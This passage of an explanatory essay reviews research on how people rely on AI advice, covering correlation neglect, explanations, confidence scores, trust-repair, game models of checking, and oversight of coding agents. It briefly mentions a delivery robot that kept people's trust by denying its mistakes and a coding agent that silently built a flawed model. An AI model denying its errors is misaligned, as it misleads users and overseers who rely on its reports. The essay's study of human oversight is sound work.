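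An experimenter can distinguish these two explanations only by knowing what people looked at. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked the AI's answers elsewhere, so their results fit either explanation. The dermatology study is more useful because doctors had to assess every source before making their final decision. They still abandoned correct answers, so not looking at the sources can't be the whole explanation. Automation bias may not be the whole explanation either, since some of the sources may have seemed to favour the wrong answer.

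Alternatively, people may follow AI to save themselves the effort of thinking. Consistent with this, people asked for less advice and overrode it more often when they were paid for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people held accountable for their accuracy followed fewer wrong automated recommendations.

But saving effort doesn't easily explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because typing those words is less work than asking a chatbot, reading its reply and typing an answer. Participants in experiment 2 still asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions when they had nothing to gain by being right. They may have felt they owed the researchers an answer, but they weren't avoiding work. The result of the puzzle experiment is also hard to explain by saving effort. Its 30-second deadline should have made the chatbot's answers a more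 attractive shortcut, but it didn't lead people to follow the wrong ones more often.

Shaw and Nave suggest that people take fluency as a sign of knowledge, as do Marcoccia and colleagues. Fluency is often a reasonable clue between humans, because someone who doesn't know an answer tends to hesitate. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. People might also take the speed of its reply as a sign of knowledge.

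This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because neither set of experiments varied how fluent or fast the answers were. The large rise in confidence would also occur if people believed that chatbots know a lot about films. An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations by presenting the same wrong answer as a polished paragraph, as a single word, or after a long delay. The dermatology results suggest that fluency alone isn't enough to persuade experts. Doctors who already had the right answer kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where CORA gave a wrong answer that no source seemed to support.

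### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong when they agree with a machine. Suppose a searcher looks through a window and judges that there is a 5% chance of danger, and a robot looks through the same window and reports the same figure. If the robot detected nothing that she missed, the chance is still 5%. That is above the 3.3% threshold for the original gear, so she should wear it. But if she treats the report as independent evidence, and danger was as likely as not before either of them looked, she will multiply the two odds of 1 to 19 and get 1 to 361. She will then put the chance of danger at 0.3% and go in without the gear.

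Economists call this *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models its effect on decisions made with AI, and Kong and colleagues develop a model with two separate biases. One is a failure to notice how much of the AI's evidence the person already has, a share they call λ. The other is giving the AI's evidence too much or too little weight, β, where 1 is the right weight. A person who ignores the overlap completely calculates:

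log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

Someone who allowed for the overlap would reduce both weights. If she and the AI were equally accurate, each weight would be 1/(1 + λ), so with complete overlap she would take the average.

In this model, a weak AI system can make a person who ignores the overlap less accurate than she would be alone, but only if:

λ > 1 − β/2

Suppose someone gives an AI's advice the right weight but overlooks how much of its evidence she already has, an error called correlation neglect. The advice will make her decisions worse only if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If she gives it half that weight, the overlap must be above 75%. Under-trust can therefore partly compensate for correlation neglect, and encouraging someone to trust an accurate machine more could make her decisions worse.

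The model also implies that double-counting has little effect on accuracy when β is 1. A person who is right 76% of the time alone never falls below about 75%, whatever the AI's ability and however much their evidence overlaps. Double-counting mostly inflates confidence in answers the person and the AI already share. It does more harm when decisions depend on how sure someone is, as with the searcher's gear, or when the person also gives the AI too much weight.

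WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a press release about the research, overstates the danger when it warns that a team can do worse than either member would alone if correlation neglect and overlap are both high. Where AI makes the person less accurate in the model, the two together still do better than the AI alone.

The ChatBench data show little sign of this harm, and the measurable problem in them was under-trust. Kong and colleagues estimate that 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with what people already knew, rising to about 20% in maths. With a β of 0.285, the overlap would have to exceed 86% before AI made people less accurate. The data also rule out complete correlation neglect, but there was too little overlap to show how well people allowed for it.

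Radiology provides better evidence of double-counting, because the doctor and the AI look at the same image. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight but also treated it as independent of their own, which can lead them to count part of the same evidence twice. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made them less accurate than they were without the AI.

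A language model's answers can come to overlap with a user's views over the course of a conversation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the risk that a diagnosis suggested by a doctor will reappear in the model's later output as if the model had reached it independently. A doctor who mentions pneumonia early on and later sees it in the model's conclusion may take this as a second opinion, even though the model may only be repeating her suggestion.

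## What makes reliance more or less appropriate

Designers have tried many ways to help people follow a machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis count seven in which such an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five in which it made reliance less appropriate and six in which it had no clear effect. These figures are a poor guide to what works. They add up to 18 rather than 22, and the categories can overlap. One experiment is on the positive list for the effect of effort and on the negative list for the effect of a harder task. The negative list also includes people's inflated views of their own competence, which are not a proposed remedy.

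A remedy can also have opposite effects when the machine is right and when it is wrong. A single verdict can hide this, so researchers have to report the two cases separately.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people reject bad advice by showing them the bad reason behind it. For example, if an AI system calls a beer review positive because of the word "great" in "a great disappointment", a reader who sees "great" highlighted can spot the mistake.

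Bansal and colleagues' *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this with beer reviews, book reviews and the law-school questions described earlier. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that got 84% of them right. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. Another also saw the words that had most influenced the answer. On beer reviews, people without help were right 82% of the time, the first group 89% and the second 88%. The difference between the two assisted groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

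Those averages combined two opposite effects. For both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Carelessness is not an obvious explanation, because people learned after each review whether they had been right, and they earned 5 cents for every correct answer. They earned at least 50 cents more if they got over 90% right, which nobody could do by always following the AI.

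The law questions suggest why this happens. No software could write good explanations for them, so one of the researchers prepared a short argument for every possible answer, all in the same tone. Most answers can be argued for, so a wrong recommendation came with an argument as polished as the argument for a right one.

The researchers also tried showing the evidence on both sides, but only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

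In the salary study by Papantonis and Belle, explanations improved people's understanding of the model. But when both the person and the model were confident, seeing the model's advice made people slightly less accurate, and the drop was statistically significant only in the group that saw explanations. Everyone in that group had passed a short test on how to read the explanations, so confusing charts are unlikely to be the reason. Someone can know how a model weighs age and education and still not know that a particular lawyer earns less than it predicts.

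The effect of the robot scout's explanations is harder to assess, because the analysis of the 24-building search did not separate it from the effect of the robot's reliability, or separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. A useful explanation would include what the robot had checked. If the robot reports that its chemical sensor found nothing but the searcher smells gas, she knows which part of the advice to doubt.

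### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that explanations often fail because people weigh whether using them is worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and with the money at stake. In some conditions, explanations reduced it. Paying for accuracy also made people more careful in the film-trivia experiments.

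The argument can be written as a rule. Let *e* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* the loss from missing it and *k* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when:

*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, each mistake wastes ten minutes, and a check takes two minutes and always works. Checking saves only one minute on average, less than the time it takes, so a sensible person will skip it. An explanation that cuts the check to 30 seconds makes it worthwhile even if the check then reveals only 80% of mistakes, because it saves 48 seconds on average. But if the explanation is so persuasive that people spot only 40% of mistakes, checking saves only 24 seconds and they are better off not doing it.

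The two sets of results would be consistent if the usefulness of an explanation depended on whether it makes the answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Tracing a marked route through a maze is much quicker than finding one, so showing the route makes a wrong answer easy to detect. Highlighting a few words in a review doesn't help in this way, because the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the highlighted words are misleading.

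### Stated confidence

A confidence score gives people more direct help in telling right advice from wrong. In the review experiments, the researchers first adjusted the AI's scores to match how often it was really right. They then divided the 50 reviews into a more confident half and a less confident half:

| AI's confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 89% | 24 | 1 |
| Below about 89% | 18 | 7 |

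Unaided people judged beer reviews with 82% accuracy. Someone with that accuracy who accepted the AI's answer in the top row and judged the other 25 reviews alone would get 44.5 of the 50 right on average, or 89%, the same as the group that saw confidence scores. The match may be a coincidence, because people's accuracy is probably below 82% on the reviews that are difficult for the AI. Still, it shows how much a good confidence score can help without any explanation. But the score gives no warning of the one mistake in the top row.

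People weigh the machine's confidence against their own. In three of the four groups in the salary study, advice improved accuracy when the person was unsure and the model was confident. When the person was confident and the model was not, accuracy hardly changed. People said they relied on the model 7.8% less when they were confident, and only 2.4% more when the model was confident.

Many AI systems also state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and then learned whether it was. The numbers of dots were actually equal, so the only useful clue was the confidence score. The AI was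 right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its scores differed:

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials → last 10 | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% → 86% | 72% → 90% | 48% → 18% |
| Too high | 55% → 87% | – → 92% | 62% → 19% |
| Too low | 62% → 88% | – | – |
| Reversed (high means probably wrong) | 42% → 69% | 51% → 73% | 68% → 35% |

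People learned to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they had become better at telling them apart.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for how people translate the AI's stated confidence into their own estimate of its chance of being right:

log-odds of their estimate = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Here *b* is baseline trust, and *w* is how much attention people pay to differences in the score. In the group with the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while *w* rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. At the start, these people would have taken a stated confidence of 60% to mean that the AI had about a 70% chance of being right. By the end, they would have taken it to mean about a one-in-three chance. Given how the experiment generated the scores, the true chance was about 1%, so they had moved in the right direction but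 not far enough.

The model updates both numbers after every trial, in proportion to how surprising the result was. For someone in this group who thought an answer had an 80% chance of being right, *b* fell by 0.37 if the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.06 if it was right.

Reversed confidence scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the people who saw them were still right at most 60% of the time, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Apparently, people can adjust for an adviser who exaggerates, but many don't learn to treat high confidence as a sign that the adviser is likely to be wrong.

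### Practice with visible errors

The dots experiment is also good evidence that practice can work under very favourable conditions. Half the AI's answers were wrong, feedback was immediate, and the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that a perfect user would have been right 97% of the time. The median session took nine minutes. With an AI system that is right 95% of the time, 50 cases would contain only two or three mistakes to learn from. A doctor might take hours to work through those cases and wait weeks to learn the correct diagnoses.

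Practice with a system can also make people's reliance on it less appropriate. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people debugged an AI system, and Raees and Papangelis list the effect as negative, under the heading "poor impression". This suggests that seeing a series of errors may lower people's opinion of the whole system. In the terms of the dots experiment, they would lower *b* without raising *w*, and so reject more good advice along with the bad.

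Training should show a machine's mistakes next to similar cases that it got right. A searcher who sees only a robot's failures won't learn when to overrule it. She can learn this if she sees it succeed in dry basements and fail in damp ones.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also interrupt the habit of accepting advice quickly by using *cognitive forcing* features, such as making people give their own answer before the AI's appears. Raees and Papangelis list an experiment on these features by Buçinca and colleagues both among the positive results and among the experiments in which explanations based on examples had no effect.

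Most research on advice cannot test this remedy, because 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer first. The reanalysis of re-arrest predictions described earlier did compare answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. People who answered first came closer to following the AI the right number of times, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. On that evidence, answering first mostly makes people more independent, which helps those who follow the AI too much but could hurt those who already reject too much good advice.

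Answering alone also takes time on every case. The law-school questions took about a minute each, so if an AI system is wrong on one question in ten, people spend about ten minutes answering alone for every mistake they could catch. If they are right on 70% of the questions the AI gets wrong, they spend about 14 minutes for each correct answer they could use to overrule it, and they may still not use that answer.

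Asking people for a first answer only when the AI is unsure would take less work. In the review experiments, the half of the cases where the AI was less confident contained seven of the eight mistakes, so this rule would have halved the work and missed only one chance to catch an error. When unsure, the AI would have to hide its answer until the person had responded.

### Apology and repair

After a machine fails, designers may want to restore people's trust in it. Chen and colleagues, drawing on research about human teams, say that people usually keep relying on a capable partner who makes occasional mistakes, but withdraw quickly if they suspect deception. They add that failures by AI systems are harder to recover from because these systems lack the reputations and familiar roles that help people make sense of a colleague's error.

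More trust is not always the right goal, though. Suppose a robot scout advises on 100 buildings. In 20 laboratories it is right half the time because its chemical sensor is clogged, and in the other 80 buildings it is right 95% of the time. The searcher is right 70% of the time on her own. After a mistake in a laboratory, she might stop listening to the robot altogether. An apology might persuade her to follow it everywhere again, while a report of the clogged sensor would let her follow it everywhere except in laboratories:

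| Searcher's response | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she follows | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | 0 of 86 | 0 of 14 | 70 |
| Follows it everywhere | 86 of 86 | 14 of 14 | 86 |
| Follows it outside laboratories | 76 of 86 | 4 of 14 | 90 |

(When she doesn't follow the robot, she uses her own judgement and may reach the same answer.)

The apology helps in this example because the robot is better than she is overall. The same apology from a worse robot would do harm. Experiments that measure only how much trust returns can't distinguish these cases. The delivery robot that protected people's trust by denying its mistakes would score well in such an experiment.

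### When checking dies out

All of these remedies depend on people continuing to check. In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, trust is defined as checking a partner less often, and checking costs something. The model has users, who choose whether to adopt an AI system and whether to monitor it, and developers, who choose whether to make it safe. With the values used in most of the simulations, a user's average payoff per round over ten rounds is:

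| User | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Checks every round and leaves if the system is unsafe | 4 − *k* | −0.08 − *k* |
| Does the same, but after three safe rounds checks only one in four | 4 − 0.475*k* | −0.08 − *k* |

*k* is the amount a check subtracts from the user's payoff. Checking limits the harm from an unsafe system to one round in ten, so −0.8 becomes −0.08. A fifth type of user checks less often after repeated bad experiences.

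If a share *u* of developers is unsafe, checking every round saves 0.72*u* on average. Never checking is therefore better whenever:

*u* < *k* / 0.72

With a cost of 0.1, constant checking is worthwhile only if at least 14% of developers are unsafe. The more relaxed strategy in the last row is worse than never checking only when fewer than about 7% are unsafe. With a cost of 1, constant checking isn't worthwhile even if every developer is unsafe.

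When users stop checking, developers can earn more by being unsafe. A safe developer earns 3.5 from each user. An unsafe one saves the cost of safety and earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who does, so being unsafe is more profitable once fewer than about 11% of users are checking. If checking succeeds in making developers safe, users no longer have a reason to check, and once they stop, developers no longer have a reason to be safe.

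In simulations by Bashir and colleagues, developers built safe systems when users could check them at low cost. When a check cost 0.5, safety repeatedly collapsed and recovered. When it cost 1, developers built unsafe systems and users stopped using the technology. A penalty larger than the cost of safety can prevent this, because unsafe developers then earn less than safe ones even if no user checks. But the model applies the penalty to every unsafe system in use, which assumes that someone else has identified the unsafe systems at no cost to the user.

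In the model, developers are consistently safe or unsafe, so one check reveals a lot. But when a good machine makes occasional mistakes, finding one doesn't prevent the next, so the earlier rule applies to each piece of work. If a check takes two minutes, reveals 80% of mistakes and saves an hour for each one it reveals, it is worthwhile only when the machine is wrong more than 4.2% of the time. Someone who stops checking everything when the error rate falls from 10% to 2% is therefore not being complacent.

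She would be unwise to stop checking completely, however, because she would not notice if the machine got worse. Suppose its error rate rises to 20%. If she checks one job in four, she will catch her first mistake after 25 jobs on average, when the machine has made about five. If she checks one in ten, it will take about 63 jobs, and the machine will have made 12 or 13 mistakes. While the machine is still good, checking one job in four adds a net 16 seconds per job, which is a reasonable amount of time for that protection.

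### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent can write code, analyse data or prepare a report in many steps with little help. Its user decides how often to check the work, rather than whether to accept a single answer. If she misses an early mistake, it may spoil everything built on it.

A simple model shows what this choice involves. Suppose a look takes *k* hours and reveals any mistake, the agent makes *m* mistakes an hour, and all work after a mistake is wasted until the next look. If she looks every *T* hours, the average cost per hour is roughly *k*/*T* for looking and *mT*/2 for wasted work. The total is lowest when:

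*T* = √(2*k*/*m*)

If checking an agent's work takes its supervisor three minutes and the agent makes a mistake every ten hours, she should check once an hour (counting an hour of the agent's work as worth an hour of hers). If the agent becomes four times as reliable, she should check every two hours. The interval between checks should therefore grow with the agent's reliability, but more slowly.

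Looking at a machine's output may not reveal every mistake. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions noted, so participants had to invent a substitute.

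Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same figures it then used for prediction. This is like labelling everyone who attends few meetings a "leaver" and then predicting leaving from the number of meetings attended. The resulting model appears to be about 90% accurate or better, but it gives no information about who will leave. Of the 15 people who produced a model, 11 had this flaw in their work, and none of the 11 noticed it.

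Expertise helped, but didn't always. When asked afterwards what their model did, people with more data-science experience scored 51% on average, and the others scored 22%. The only two people who noticed or avoided the flaw were experienced data scientists. But three of the eight experts, who had left nearly everything to the agent, scored zero on understanding. One of them set several agents to work and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

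The seven people who understood their work best completed only 30% of the task on average, against 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. Some of that trade-off comes from the deadline, since the company normally gave job applicants several days for the same task. The figures are also rough, because they come from only 20 people at one company. Still, they show that staying involved means finishing less, which gives anyone judged on how much they finish a reason to be less involved.

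People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using the agent, but their work was neither more complete nor more valid. People also misjudged how much control they would keep. Seven of the 12 less experienced participants kept less control than they had said they would, and none kept more.

Two participants had the agent review its own work and completed the whole task, but both missed the flaw. Careful reading was not enough either. In a separate exercise without AI, 70% of participants noticed that an analysis had left out an important group of employees, but nobody noticed that its text described a negative relationship where the figures showed practically none (a correlation of −0.005). To find that mistake, they had to compare the claim with the number beside it.

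### Whether fewer approvals mean over-trust

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Ma and colleagues note that users can waive these requests more and more easily. Waiving them does not necessarily mean that a user trusts the agent too much, because the number of approvals may be a poor measure of oversight.

People can approve a step without examining it. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, five of which are mistakes. One user approves every step as it appears and catches none of the mistakes. Another lets the agent run without asking for approval but watches its progress and interrupts it six times, catching four of the five mistakes and needlessly interrupting two of the 95 good steps. As with advice, the useful comparison is between what people do when the machine is wrong and what they do when it is right.

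Experienced users may have good reasons to monitor at a higher level. One data scientist in the study said he now reads summaries instead of code in his daily work, but does more of the early work manually when a dataset is unfamiliar. He varies his checking with how well he knows the task, as appropriate reliance requires. A summary may also be enough to reveal a serious error to someone who knows what to expect. For example, if a summary shows that a model predicts resignations with near-perfect accuracy, a data scientist should be suspicious even before reading the code.

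Another expert stayed hands-off even on the unfamiliar task, saying, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." His refusal was reasonable, but he was also the one who ran out of time before reviewing the result. He had given up one kind of monitoring without replacing it, which is a better sign of over-reliance than the number of approvals.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works only when the user can undo the damage. She can throw away a bad chart, but she can't recall an email to every customer or recover a deleted database that has no backup. She should keep the approval request for steps like these, no matter how reliable the agent has been. Approval requests should also be few enough that she still reads each one.
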